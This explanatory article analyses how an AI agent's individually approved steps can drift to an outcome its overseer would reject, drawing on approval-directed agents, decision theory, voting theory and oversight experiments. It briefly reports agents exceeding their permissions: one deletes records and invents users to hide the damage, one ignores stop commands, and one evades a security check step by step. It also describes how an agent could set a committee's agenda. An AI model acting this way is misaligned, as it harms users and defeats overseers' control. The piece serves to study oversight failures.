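# How individually approved AI actions can add up to an outcome the overseer would reject

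## What incremental drift is, and how approval of single actions works

Incremental drift is a way human oversight of an AI system can fail without anyone breaking a rule. The system asks permission for each action and a person grants it every time, but the result is one that the same person would have rejected if someone had described it at the start. The problem has become practical with the spread of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions in other software, such as sending messages, editing files or changing settings. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pause for human permission as the most common safeguard on such agents. It gives the name "cumulative authorization failure" to a close relative of drift, in which a permitted action completes a forbidden sequence.

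Suppose a customer-support desk automatically closes a ticket when the customer has not answered its last message within 30 days. The company puts an AI agent in charge of keeping the queue short, and the agent needs the support manager's approval to change any setting. The agent proposes a limit of 28 days, and the manager agrees because few customers reply that late. Later the agent proposes 26 days, then 24, and the manager agrees each time. After 14 approved proposals, the limit is 2 days. A customer who gets a question from the desk on Friday afternoon and reads it on Monday morning finds the ticket closed.

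If somebody had asked the manager before the first proposal whether a two-day limit would be all right, the manager would have said no.

The manager in this example is the *overseer*, the person or body whose approval an AI system needs before it acts. Each of the 14 answers is a *step approval*, a yes or no to one proposed action before the agent carries it out. The no to a two-day limit is the *advance verdict*, the answer the overseer would give if shown the end state before the first step. An agent's *trajectory* is the ordered record of its actions and their effects in one task or deployment. *Incremental drift* is a sequence of approved steps whose end state the overseer would have rejected in advance.

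The advance verdict is hypothetical because nobody asks the manager the question at the start, so the approval record shows 14 approvals and no conflict. The definition also doesn't assume that the manager would have been right to say no. By the seventh cut, the manager may have learned that customers who stay silent for a week never write back, which makes a very short limit better than it would have sounded on the first day. Drift in this sense is a mismatch between the advance verdict and the approvals, and it takes a further argument to show which is right.

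### How an agent asks

Software handles step approval by pausing the agent's run. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents with the company's tools, gives an example similar to the ticket desk, in which a support agent can cancel orders. The developer marks the cancellation tool as needing approval. When the model calls the tool, the software doesn't run the call. It records an interruption and returns it to the developer's application with the run's saved state. The application then gets a yes or no from a person or a written policy, and the run resumes where it stopped, even if the answer arrives much later.

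A reviewer is asked to approve a tool call and its arguments, such as cancelling order 123, and the request contains most of what they need for that decision. Such a request is less useful to the ticket manager. A request to set the limit to 16 days includes the number 16, and a thoughtful developer might add that the current limit is 18, but the original limit of 30 doesn't appear. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to give the reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to evaluate it. That is sensible advice, but whether the needed context includes the original limit depends on whether one thinks the reviewer is evaluating the latest cut or the limit as a whole.

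Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has a similar arrangement. In Manual mode it stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Users can also choose a plan mode, in which the agent studies the task and writes a plan. In most sessions it cannot edit anything until the user approves that plan. The user then decides whether to approve each edit or let the edits through.

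A plan describes where the work is going, so judging a plan comes closer to judging the outcome in advance than judging a single command does. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. These are a vendor's figures about its own product, in a post that argues for fewer prompts, and part of the gap has other explanations. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic grants, and users may reject a plan simply to get a better draft, since the refusal option in Claude Code reads "No, keep planning". Still, the figures fit the idea that people object more readily when they can see where the work is going.

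Anthropic responded to the 97% figure by taking people out of most of these decisions. In auto mode, now the default for interactive Claude Code sessions, a second model reviews actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. This is an improvement because a program does not tire of prompts as a person might. But a cut from 18 days to 16 is neither destructive nor irreversible, so a filter that looks for dangerous single actions would most likely allow it and the 13 other cuts.

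### Approval as a theory of safe agents

Approval had a place in the theory of AI safety before any of these products existed. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), proposed building agents around approval in his essay *Approval directed agents*, which appears on the explanatory website Arbital. Christiano (2018) later included the essay in a sequence on iterated amplification, his approach to alignment at the time.

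Much of the worry about advanced AI concerned systems that pursue a goal, because a capable system with a slightly wrong goal could do great damage. Christiano proposed an agent without that kind of goal, called Arthur, which chooses actions by estimating how its overseer, Hugh, would rate them. From the available actions, Arthur takes the action *a* with the highest expected rating, E[R(*a*)], where R(*a*) is the answer between 0 and 1 that Hugh would give to the question "how good is *a*?" after a few hours of thought. Arthur uses an expected rating because it cannot be certain what Hugh would say.

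Christiano's agent predicts how Hugh would rate an action instead of asking him to approve it, so Hugh doesn't have to be present. The imagined Hugh can therefore think for as long as he likes, with powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. A person answering an approval prompt decides only whether an action is acceptable, while Christiano's agent looks for the action that Hugh would rate highest. An agent that proposes anything the ticket manager will accept can lower the limit step by step to 2 days, but one that proposes only what the manager would rate highest has to stop as soon as the manager, on reflection, prefers the current limit to a shorter one.

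Christiano also noted that a rating scheme can mislead an agent even when the overseer is sincere. In his example, the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse and believes that Hugh knows for sure whether it will. If Hugh gives a 1 to the best action and a 0 to everything else, the agent drives across, because crossing is probably the best action. To prevent this, Hugh must make his ratings reflect how bad each mistake is, for instance by rating a wrong crossing very low and excess caution only slightly below the best action. Simple approval leaves out the same kind of information. Approving a cut from 18 days to 16 shows that the manager finds it tolerable, but not how close the manager thought it came to being intolerable.

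Christiano expected an agent that follows approval to "fail gracefully" after a design mistake. Such an agent usually has no motive to conceal the problem, unlike an agent with the wrong goal, which would see correction as getting in the way of that goal. If Hugh were so apathetic that he evaluated actions only superficially, Christiano thought, the agent would work half-heartedly and people would soon notice, unless Hugh had deliberately approved of actions that hid the mistake. In Arbital's *Act based agents* he added that even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to guess that a user would not approve of being killed. An agent whose picture of its user is only roughly right will still ask the user what to do, and he expected these questions to correct the rest over time.

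Drift is a problem for this argument because it leaves no point at which someone would notice that something is wrong. A half-hearted agent does visibly poor work, but the ticket agent's work looks good at every check because the queue keeps shrinking and the manager has agreed to every change. The agent asks what to do 14 times, but its questions never lead to a correction.

While discussing how an agent should make its internal decisions, Christiano wrote that steps Hugh rates highly lead to overall behaviour Hugh would approve of, *if Hugh is coherent*. The ticket manager doesn't meet that condition, having approved each of 14 cuts while being disposed to reject their sum. Christiano also conceded that agents of this kind "only have as much foresight as the user", which he regarded as their common drawback and, in some sense, the reason they are robust. An agent might be able to predict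 that the cuts will end at 2 days, but the prediction affects its actions only if the manager would take it into account.

None of this refutes Christiano's idealized proposal, in which Hugh rates actions by their expected consequences. If Hugh spent several hours on the eighth cut, he would probably look up the first seven and ask where the series was heading. Real approval prompts rely on the authority of that careful overseer, but the person answering them sees one action and has a few seconds to decide.

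### Failures that resemble drift

A single bad approval can also leave an overseer with a result they would have refused. In an example from Anthropic, someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. An automatic check caught the mismatch. If a person had approved the request by mistake, that one action would have caused all the harm, and reading its prompt more carefully would have prevented it. The ticket case has no such prompt, because although any refusal would have halted the series, the cut from 18 days to 16 is no less reasonable to approve than the one before it.

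Other agents act without approval, or against instructions. Huang's student essay *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (2026) retells two well-known incidents. An investor building a product with Replit's coding agent had written his limits in capital letters, but on the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and invented four thousand users to cover the damage. A researcher at Meta told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and then wait. It began deleting them and continued while she sent stop commands from her phone. Neither incident is a case of drift, because nobody approved the decisive actions. Still, Huang's point that an approval record might show "forty-seven green lights" and nothing about where they lead describes drift very well. The remedy for both incidents is a barrier that the agent cannot pass without permission, like the one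 the ticket agent respects.

The same distinction applies to authorization drift, despite the similar name. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an agent widening its own access while it pursues the user's goal, without asking the overseer. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email searches a manager's mailbox for useful details when the contact record it already has would do.

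Other errors go unreviewed. An agent left alone for months can move away from its intended role, and the change may be as hard to see in any one exchange as a two-day cut is. The taxonomy *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 56 of 695 incidents as "accumulated behavioral drift". In 43 of the 56, the main cause was adaptation: what the agent retained from earlier exchanges pushed its later behaviour in directions the user had not asked for. In others, the agent kept working toward its objective while its decisions moved away from that objective, and the divergence showed only in the accumulated results. Regular review might catch this kind of drift because the agent's behaviour changes. The ticket agent, by contrast, behaves the same on the last day as on the first, and its manager already reviews everything.

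Incremental drift also needs no ill intent. Nobody in the ticket example has to want a two-day limit. The agent has been told to keep the queue short, and it proposes small changes, as a cautious colleague would. The manager may even have asked for small changes as a precaution. Cao and colleagues provide some support for the broader point that agents can overstep without malice or an attacker. They gave 13 language models tasks that had both a permitted route and a tempting forbidden shortcut, and the models that completed the most tasks took a forbidden step in 43% to 61% of runs. The tasks were built to tempt, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, and the test concerned access that nobody had approved, but it does show that trying to be useful can be enough to make an agent overstep.

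Several mechanisms can turn harmless-looking approvals into drift, and they can work together. The overseer's standard may shift, so that the manager compares each proposal with the current limit instead of the original 30 days. Someone who wants the end state can use *salami tactics*, cutting a large change into pieces too small to provoke a refusal. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that one of its models got around a security check through steps that could each look acceptable. *Escalation of commitment* sets in when the manager has defended eight cuts and would have to admit a mistake to refuse the ninth. With habit, a manager who thought for a minute before approving a request in the first week approves the tenth without thinking. Through *path dependence*, early steps change which later ones are possible. Once the company has reduced its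 support staff to match the shorter queue, going back to 30 days may cost more than the manager can spend.

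## When a chain of approved steps can end in a rejected outcome

Each of these mechanisms depends on some weakness in how the overseer judges proposals. An overseer without such weaknesses provably cannot drift, whatever the agent proposes.

Let *s*₀ be the state before the first proposal, *s*₁ the state after the overseer has answered it, and so on up to *s*ₙ. Suppose the overseer has a fixed ranking of states. The ranking is *complete*, meaning that for any two states, the overseer holds that one is at least as good as the other. It is also *transitive*, meaning that if *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* is at least as good as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*. The overseer fully foresees the result of each step and approves the step only if that result is at least as good as the present state. If the overseer refuses, the state stays the same.

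The claim is that the end state *s*ₙ is at least as good as the start, *s*₀. Before the first proposal, the state is *s*₀, which is as good as itself. Now suppose that after *k* proposals the state *s*ₖ is at least as good as *s*₀. If the overseer refuses the next proposal, the state doesn't change. If the overseer approves it, the new state is at least as good as *s*ₖ and so, by transitivity, at least as good as *s*₀. The claim therefore holds after any number of proposals. An overseer like this would have had no reason to call the end state worse than the start, even if shown it in advance. If value is measured numerically, 14 changes cannot add up to a fall when none of them is negative.

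The guarantee is limited, because the end state may be bad if the overseer's ranking is foolish, and a different series of steps might have led to a much better one. The proof is still useful for diagnosis. Since the support manager's approvals did end in drift, at least one of the proof's assumptions must be false at the ticket desk.

### What has to fail

| What the proof needs | How it can fail at the ticket desk | What tends to cause the failure |
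|---|---|---|
| The overseer approves no losses | The manager lets a slightly harmful cut through because arguing about it isn't worth the time | Salami tactics |
| The ranking is complete and transitive | The manager approves whatever improves most of the figures on a dashboard | Rules that count improvements without weighing them, and committee votes |
| The standard stays fixed | A 16-day limit that sounded harsh in January seems normal by June | Reference points that move, and escalation of commitment |
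| The overseer sees every effect, including how a step interacts with earlier ones | Customers now get their reminder after the ticket has closed | Habit, and requests that leave out the earlier steps |
| Refusal leaves things as they are | After staff cuts, a refusal leaves a queue that nobody can work through | Path dependence |

The manager compared each proposal with the current limit instead of the original 30 days. This is dangerous only in combination with another failure, such as a willingness to accept small losses. The overseer in the proof also compares each proposal with the latest state, and comes to no harm.

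Interactions between steps are easy to miss because each step can be harmless on its own. Suppose the desk reminds customers of an unanswered question once a week. The agent asks to send the reminder after ten days, which is harmless while tickets stay open for 30. It also asks to close tickets after eight days, which some customers can accept as long as a reminder reaches them on the seventh. Together, the two changes mean that no customer gets a reminder before the ticket closes. An overseer who ignores the first change when reviewing the second is relying on a reminder schedule that no longer applies. The cumulative authorization failures that Hossain and colleagues describe have this form.

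Drift can also occur when every approval was right, if refusing an action doesn't preserve the status quo. Suppose the company moves one person off the support desk each month. If the manager refuses a cut to the limit, the desk still gets worse, because fewer people handle the same number of tickets. The manager may correctly judge each cut to be better than refusing it and still end up in a state that ranks below the start. In that case, responsibility lies with whoever moved the staff.

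### Small losses and small decisions

An overseer's *tolerance* is the largest worsening they let pass, measured from a *reference point*, the state against which they judge whether a change is acceptable. A tolerance is usually sensible, since arguing about a 2% loss can take more effort than the loss is worth. But suppose an agent proposes thirty changes in a row, each of which destroys 2% of the remaining value, and the overseer approves them all. That leaves 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, of the original value. The overseer would presumably have refused a single proposal to give up 45%.

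A stricter tolerance only makes the decline take more approvals, and software can easily produce more proposals. If the overseer accepts losses of only 1%, an agent that sends 60 proposals instead of 30 still ends up with about 55% of the original, because 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55. If the overseer instead measures every proposal against the original state, a 2% tolerance limits the total loss to 2%. A moving reference point allows larger losses because "good enough in place of" is not transitive. The overseer accepts 98 in place of 100 and 96 in place of 98, but would never accept 55 in place of 100.

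The economist Alfred Kahn described a similar pattern in markets in 1966 and called it "the tyranny of small decisions". He got the idea from the loss of passenger trains to Ithaca, New York. The trains ran in all weather, but in good weather travellers chose cars, buses or planes, and the railway could not cover its costs from bad days alone. Each traveller decided only about one trip, and nobody asked them whether Ithaca should have a railway. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes a passage in which Kahn supposes that 100 consumers each choose an option *x* and that the market responds with the large outcome *X*, equal to 100*x*. The same consumers would not necessarily have voted for *X* if asked. Kahn wrote that a consumer can be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises his ...".

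The ticket manager's context is narrow in the same way, but the manager can stop the series alone. A single traveller who saw the problem clearly and took the train out of loyalty would not have saved it. Drift with one overseer ought therefore to be easier to prevent than the kind Kahn described, provided the overseer can see it.

Kahn thought the remedy was to present the large choice to people as a single choice. According to Living Economics, an economics website, this means offering consumers the full range of feasible alternatives as a bundle, so that they could compare roads and air travel with, say, better railways. According to the same site, markets package small decisions and only governments can put large ones to voters, which they often fail to do because of special interests or a lack of foresight. The ecologist William Odum applied the idea to environmental policy. His *Environmental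 Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982) lists the loss of farmland, acid rain and the mismanagement of the Florida Everglades among the effects of small decisions. In all these cases someone has to pose the large question, and ordinarily nobody has that job. Approval prompts for AI agents also leave the large question out unless a developer adds it.

### Judgements that run in a circle

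An overseer who sees everything, keeps the same standard throughout and never accepts a loss by that standard can still approve a series of changes that ends in an outcome they would reject, if the standard isn't transitive. Suppose the manager scores the desk on queue length, staff workload and customer satisfaction, with higher scores better, and approves any change that improves two of the three. The desk starts at (3, 3, 3).

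The agent proposes a much shorter limit. The queue and the workload improve, but customers are furious, and the desk's scores become (4, 4, 0). Next the agent proposes letting customers reopen closed tickets by phone. The queue score rises again and satisfaction recovers a little, but the calls overwhelm the staff, and the scores become (5, 1, 1). Finally, the agent proposes bringing back some of the old arrangements in a clumsy form. Workload and satisfaction each improve by a point, but the queue gets much longer, and the scores become (2, 2, 2). The manager has approved all three changes under a rule that seems strict, yet the desk is now worse on every measure than when it began.

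The rule fails because it counts improvements and ignores their size. The scores add up to 9 at the start, then 8, then 7, then 6, so a manager who added them would have refused the first proposal. The manager's rule would also approve a return from (2, 2, 2) to (3, 3, 3), and the agent could then begin again.

A ranking that leaves some states uncompared causes the same trouble as a circular one. Suppose a manager with two measures calls one state worse than another only when it is worse on both, and otherwise cannot say. If the manager approves every change they can't call worse, the desk can go from (5, 5) to (6, 2) and then to (4, 4). Neither step is worse on both measures, but the end is worse than the start on both. The proof rules this out by assuming that the overseer can always compare two states, so a state that isn't worse than another must be at least as good.

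### The self-torturer

The rules in these examples are crude, and better rules would avoid the problem. But the philosopher Warren Quinn thought that ordinary preferences can also run in a circle. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a person who wears a device that passes an electric current through the body. As the blog post *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) describes it, the device has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000, and the wearer cannot feel the difference between adjacent settings. Settings far apart do feel different, and the highest are agony.

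*Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Tenenbaum and Raffman, 2012) retells the story with a payment of $100,000 for every step up. The wearer can never turn the device down and has to keep it on, perhaps for life. At any setting, the next one feels the same and pays $100,000 more, so she prefers it. If she acts on that preference every time, she ends in unbearable pain and would gladly return all the money to get back to zero. Quinn thought most people were in this position in one way or another, and Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes his examples of one more bite of food, puffs of smoke and moments of idleness.

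The self-torturer is irrational under standard rational choice theory, which requires transitive preferences, but it is hard to say which of her choices was the mistake. Tenenbaum and Raffman report that Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy tried to explain where she goes wrong. They imagine her trying all the settings in random order and describing each one every time she feels it. For some neighbouring settings, the frequencies of her descriptions must differ at least slightly. She might call one setting moderately painful 3.7% of the time and the next one 4%. That is evidence of a real difference in pain, and a person who cares about pain should count it. Eventually the added pain outweighs another $100,000, and she should stop there. In terms of the proof, they deny that the self-torturer has full sight of what each step does to her.

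Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the wearer might care only about how she feels now, and that statistics about her descriptions on other occasions don't show that two settings feel different now. They add that the puzzle survives even if every step is slightly noticeable, since it still seems reasonable to accept a slight increase in pain for a large sum. In their most interesting objection, they suppose that each cigarette has a small, independent chance of starting a cancer. Every cigarette then offers the same pleasure and the same risk as the one before. On a theory that evaluates each choice separately, either all of them are acceptable or none are, but it seems perfectly sensible to smoke a few and then quit.

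Overseers of AI agents often face the smoker's version of the problem, in which each step adds a small risk. Suppose an agent asks permission for database changes that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying customer records. Each request looks no worse than the last, but over 1,000 approvals the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A defender of the standard theory would reply that if each change is worth its risk, then a thousand of them are roughly worth their combined risk, and that an overseer who objects to the total has underrated the single risk. This reply is partly convincing when the gains add up as steadily as the risks do.

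Tenenbaum and Raffman's own answer starts from what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. A book takes many hours of work, but no particular hour is necessary. On any afternoon, reading one more newspaper article won't prevent the writer from finishing, but a writer who always reasons this way never finishes. They conclude that a pattern of action can be irrational even though no action in it is. The writer must do enough work over the whole period, and may work at particular moments even when something else looks more attractive. The self-torturer has two such projects, a life relatively free of pain and a reasonable amount of money, and she must stop at a setting that is acceptable for both. No single setting is correct, and anywhere within an acceptable range she may refuse an offer that would be worth taking if it came alone.

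Other philosophers have proposed that she choose a stopping point beforehand and keep to it. Michael Bratman argues that if she plans to stop at setting 25 but abandons the plan when she gets there, she can expect to continue to the highest setting and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that a rational person could go on to 26 and stop there, with more money and no noticeable increase in pain, and that it is hard to say what she did wrong. They may be right about rationality, but Bratman's worry is partly a prediction that people who have just broken their own limit will keep going, and an overseer with a long record of approvals is likely to be one of them.

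Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution has critics too. In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, the philosopher Luke Elson thinks the puzzle may be a version of the sorites, the ancient paradox in which taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap. He argues that if vague projects merely give rise to sorites paradoxes, they are no reason to revise the theory of rational choice. He concludes that Tenenbaum and Raffman's argument fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds both their account and the plan-based one incomplete.

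When a manager approves an agent's actions, the main question is whether checking each step more carefully would be enough. If the standard theory is right, at least one of the 14 cuts was a mistake, and a manager with good data could have found it. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, an auditor could check all 14 and find nothing wrong with any of them, and the manager needs to be free to refuse a cut because of how far the earlier ones have already gone. The ticket desk seems closer to the standard case. Customers who reply on day 17 leave a record, so the manager can count how many a 16-day limit would shut out.

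One of Tenenbaum and Raffman's variants applies to approval prompts whichever side is right. They imagine an amnesiac self-torturer who faces the same offers but remembers none of the earlier ones and has no reason to expect more. He seems reasonable in accepting every time, even though he ends in agony, while the ordinary self-torturer, who knows the series, does not seem reasonable if she does the same. Software that shows only the latest change in its approval prompts puts the person answering them in the amnesiac's position.

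### Committees and the order of proposals

The manager who counted improvements was treating three criteria like three voters. When real voters decide, a series of majority votes can go much further astray. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) proved the best-known result of this kind. It studied committees that choose among policies differing in two or more ways, such as the sizes of two budgets. Each member has a favourite policy and prefers whatever lies closer to it. According to the online explainer *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, the theorem applies when there is no equilibrium, meaning that a majority always prefers some other policy to the current one. In that case a chain of majority votes can connect any policy with any other, so whoever sets the agenda can lead the committee to any policy.

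For example, Ana, Ben and Chloe set the budgets for phone and chat support. Ana wants to keep both at last year's level. Ben wants 40% more for phone, and Chloe wants 40% more for chat. They start with a compromise that raises both budgets by 10%. Someone else then puts three proposals to the vote, one after the other. The table shows how far each option is from each member's favourite, so lower numbers are better.

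| Proposal (phone, chat) | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10%, +10% (start) | 14.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 | |
| +29%, +29% | 41.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | Ben and Chloe |
| +29%, −28% | 40.3 | 30.1 | 73.9 | Ana and Ben |
| −28%, −28% | 39.6 | 73.5 | 73.5 | Ana and Chloe |

Each proposal passes by two votes to one. After the third, both budgets are 28% below last year's, and all three members are much worse off than they were under the compromise. At each vote the winners gain very little and the loser loses a lot, as happened when the manager counted improvements. The changes are also large, so a committee can go badly wrong even when no one splits a proposal into small steps.

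*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) shows that the result holds without this geometry, assuming only that members' preferences are continuous and that no two members' preferences coincide locally. McKelvey notes that under these conditions an agenda can lead even to outcomes that every member likes less than some available alternative.

The other assumptions are more demanding. Members must vote sincerely, each choosing the option they prefer of the two on the table without thinking about the next vote. The agenda-setter has to know what the members want, be free to propose anything, and have as many votes as the path requires. The theorem proves that a path exists but doesn't show that anyone will take it. Feld, Grofman and Miller argue that plausible agendas will probably end in the central area of the policy space, among reasonable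 compromises.

The theorem has no direct consequence for a single overseer with a complete and transitive ranking. By the induction argument, no agenda can lead that person through approved steps to an outcome they rank below the starting point. The theorem applies to one person only to the extent that they decide as a committee does, by counting criteria. It also needs at least two dimensions. If a committee votes only on how long tickets stay open, and each member likes a limit less the further it is from their favourite, the middle member's favourite beats every alternative, so no series of votes can lead the committee away from it. The theorem matters in organisations that make a board or panel the overseer, because an agent that can propose any combination of settings and predict the votes is well placed to set the agenda.

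### When foresight blocks a good first step

Ben could have avoided the worst of it by looking ahead. He voted for the second proposal because it was slightly better for him, but it made possible a third that was far worse. An overseer could likewise judge each step by where it will lead. However, in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2012) found that people who foresee the chain may refuse a change that would have been good for everyone.

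In their example, an elite rules an absolute monarchy, but both the elite and the middle class would prefer a constitutional monarchy. That change would let the middle class decide what comes next, and the middle class would choose full democracy, which the elite likes least. If the elite cares enough about the future, it keeps the absolute monarchy because the constitutional monarchy would not last.

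An overseer can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the limit is 30 days, and the support manager would prefer 20 but thinks 2 would be far worse than either. The agent proposes 20. The software treats approval as permission for later changes of the same kind, and the manager knows the agent would use that permission to lower the limit to 2. Refusing is the right decision because approving 20 would lead to 2, but it leaves the limit at 30 and the desk loses an improvement.

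The refusal makes sense only because the manager would lose control after the first approval. A manager who could count on being asked again, and on saying no at 18 days, would have no reason to turn down 20. But a manager who keeps the formal right to refuse, and doubts they will use it after a few more approvals, also has reason to turn down 20. An overseer who foresees drift can avoid it with or without a reliable way to stop later, but without one they have to reject good changes along with the bad.

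## Standards that move with each approval

An overseer can apply a rule like "not much worse than what we have now" to every proposal and still lose track of the outcome. For the support manager, "what we have now" meant 30 days at the first proposal and 18 days when the agent proposed 16.

The effect can be calculated with a small model made for this reference, which is much simpler than any real manager's judgment. The overseer has a reference point *r* and a tolerance *d*, and accepts a proposal *x* if it lies within *d* of *r*. After each approval, the reference point moves a fraction *a* of the way from *r* to *x*. An overseer with *a* = 0 compares every proposal with the starting state, and one with *a* = 1 compares it with the last proposal they approved. Values in between describe an overseer who partly remembers earlier states.

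Suppose the agent always asks for as much as the overseer will accept. At the ticket desk, *r* starts at 30 days and *d* is 2 days, so the agent proposes 28. The manager agrees, and the reference point moves to 30 − 2*a*. The shortest limit the manager will now accept is 28 − 2*a*, and each later approval lowers it by another 2*a*. In general, the first approval changes the limit by *d* and each of the next *n* − 1 approvals changes it by *a* × *d*, so the total change after *n* approvals is *d*(1 + *a*(*n* − 1)).

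| How far the reference point moves (*a*) | Limit after 14 approvals | Approvals needed to reach 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 days | never happens |
| 0.1 | 25.4 days | 131 |
| 0.5 | 15 days | 27 |
| 1 | 2 days | 14 |

Only the manager with *a* = 0 is safe in the long run. For any larger value, the limit keeps falling as long as the agent keeps asking, and *a* determines only how many requests it takes. A manager who moves a tenth of the way each time seems almost immune after 14 approvals, but an agent can easily send 131 requests.

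The model also shows that a record of approvals is not enough to determine a manager's tolerance or how far the reference point moves after each approval. Once the reference point starts to lag, the manager accepts further steps of at most *a* × *d*. A manager with a tolerance of 2 days and *a* = 0.5 would therefore have refused the second two-day cut, because 26 is three days from a reference point of 29. The manager in the example approved 14 such cuts, so either the tolerance was 2 days and the reference point moved all the way each time, or the tolerance was larger and the reference point moved only part of the way. With a tolerance of 4 days and *a* = 0.5, the same 14 cuts would pass.

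In the model, a refusal doesn't move the reference point, and the tolerance never changes. Real people may differ on both counts, and we would need evidence to show that their reference points move at all.

### Experiments on gradual and abrupt change

For years the natural evidence to cite was *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), which reports four experiments on whether people whose job is to catch cheating let more of it pass when it grows slowly. The paper compares these people to an auditor whose client stretches the accounting rules a little further each year.

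In the first experiment, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies. Each photograph came with someone's estimate of the amount, which participants could approve or reject. To approve it, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. They earned 4% of each estimate they approved, but a computer checked one time in ten, and they lost $5 if they had approved an estimate that was off by more than 10%. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents against an expected penalty of 50 cents, an average gain of only 6 cents.

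Half of the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to about $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by 40 cents a round and reached the same $14 in the eleventh round. From the eleventh round on, both groups saw the same six estimates, all far too high. Participants who had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of them, compared with 24% for those who had seen the jump.

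The second experiment tested whether people had come to believe the inflated figures. After 12 rounds of approving, participants estimated the money in the jar themselves and were paid for accuracy. The gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the abrupt group $10.23. Gino and Bazerman concluded that the gradual rise had shifted participants' sense of the true amount, though participants clearly had not come to believe the jar held $14. They interpreted this to mean that people's idea of an acceptable estimate had moved further than their idea of the truth.

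Two more experiments tested whether participants simply approved whatever paid them. In the third, half of the participants received a flat fee whatever they decided, and they still approved 31% of the inflated estimates after a gradual rise and 16% after a jump. Participants in the gradual conditions also decided faster, taking 5.6 seconds on average compared with 7.4 in the abrupt conditions. In the fourth experiment, participants earned a dollar for every correct judgement, so approving an inflated estimate cost them money. Approvals fell, but the gradual group still approved more inflated estimates than the abrupt group, 19% compared with 3%.

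These results fit the model well, with one exception. In the first experiment, only 3% of the abrupt group approved the first $14 estimate, but 37% approved the last, five rounds later. In the model, a refusal doesn't change the reference point, so this group should have kept refusing. Gino and Bazerman suggested that the participants might have got used to the inflated figures or begun to doubt their first judgement. If either explanation is right, an agent could shift an overseer's standard by repeating a request the overseer has refused.

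However, Bazerman, who published the findings with Gino, no longer stands by them. In a February 2025 note on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report where the data in their joint papers came from, he writes that he has lost faith in the paper's claims. He took part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and it did not confirm the original result. According to the same site, Gino helped collect the data for all four experiments, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data. The failed replication matters more here than the allegations about data in four of Gino's papers that The Atlantic reported, because it tested the claim itself.

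The failed replication makes the 52% and 24% figures weak evidence that human reviewers miss gradual change, so anyone making that claim needs another source. It doesn't prove that gradual change has no effect on judges, because it is only one replication of one experiment.

Research on people's own conduct doesn't fill the gap, because its results conflict. The Association for Psychological Science, in *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, summarises experiments in which people had chances to cheat. Those whose chances started small and grew cheated at twice the rate of the other groups. But *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports four experiments in which people were likelier to commit a severe act of corruption when the opportunity came all at once than when they had already committed minor ones. Taking bribes also differs from approving someone else's proposals, because a person who takes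 bribes may feel worse with every small offence, while an approver of software settings usually has no sense of having done anything wrong.

### Criteria that change while people judge AI output

Better evidence for AI oversight comes from people who grade language models' outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check a model's output automatically. The developer lists criteria for a good output. While the tool turns each one into an automatic test, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. The tool then keeps the tests that agree best with the developer's marks.

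The design assumes that the developer's criteria exist before the marking begins. Shankar and colleagues watched nine professional developers use the tool, mostly to check how well a model picked out the names mentioned in 100 tweets, and saw that marking outputs changed the developers' criteria, which they called *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing unexpected kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For instance, two developers had a criterion that the extracted items should be proper nouns, and at first they rejected any output with even one item that wasn't. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

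The developers' standard moved toward what the model was already doing. They came to tolerate common nouns after seeing a number of outputs that contained them, without any new argument for doing so. An overseer who approves an agent's proposals learns what is normal in much the same way, from a sample that the agent has chosen.

But the study is small and has no comparison group, so it cannot show how often criteria loosen or tighten. Adding a criterion makes a standard stricter, and that happened as often as reinterpretation did. Relaxing a criterion also doesn't always make it worse. Requiring every item to be a proper noun may have been a poor rule that the two developers were right to drop. Another developer, who was unsure whether names taken from hashtags should count, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". The study also dates from 2024, when models made more mistakes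 of this sort than they do now, although it is about the behaviour of the people doing the marking.

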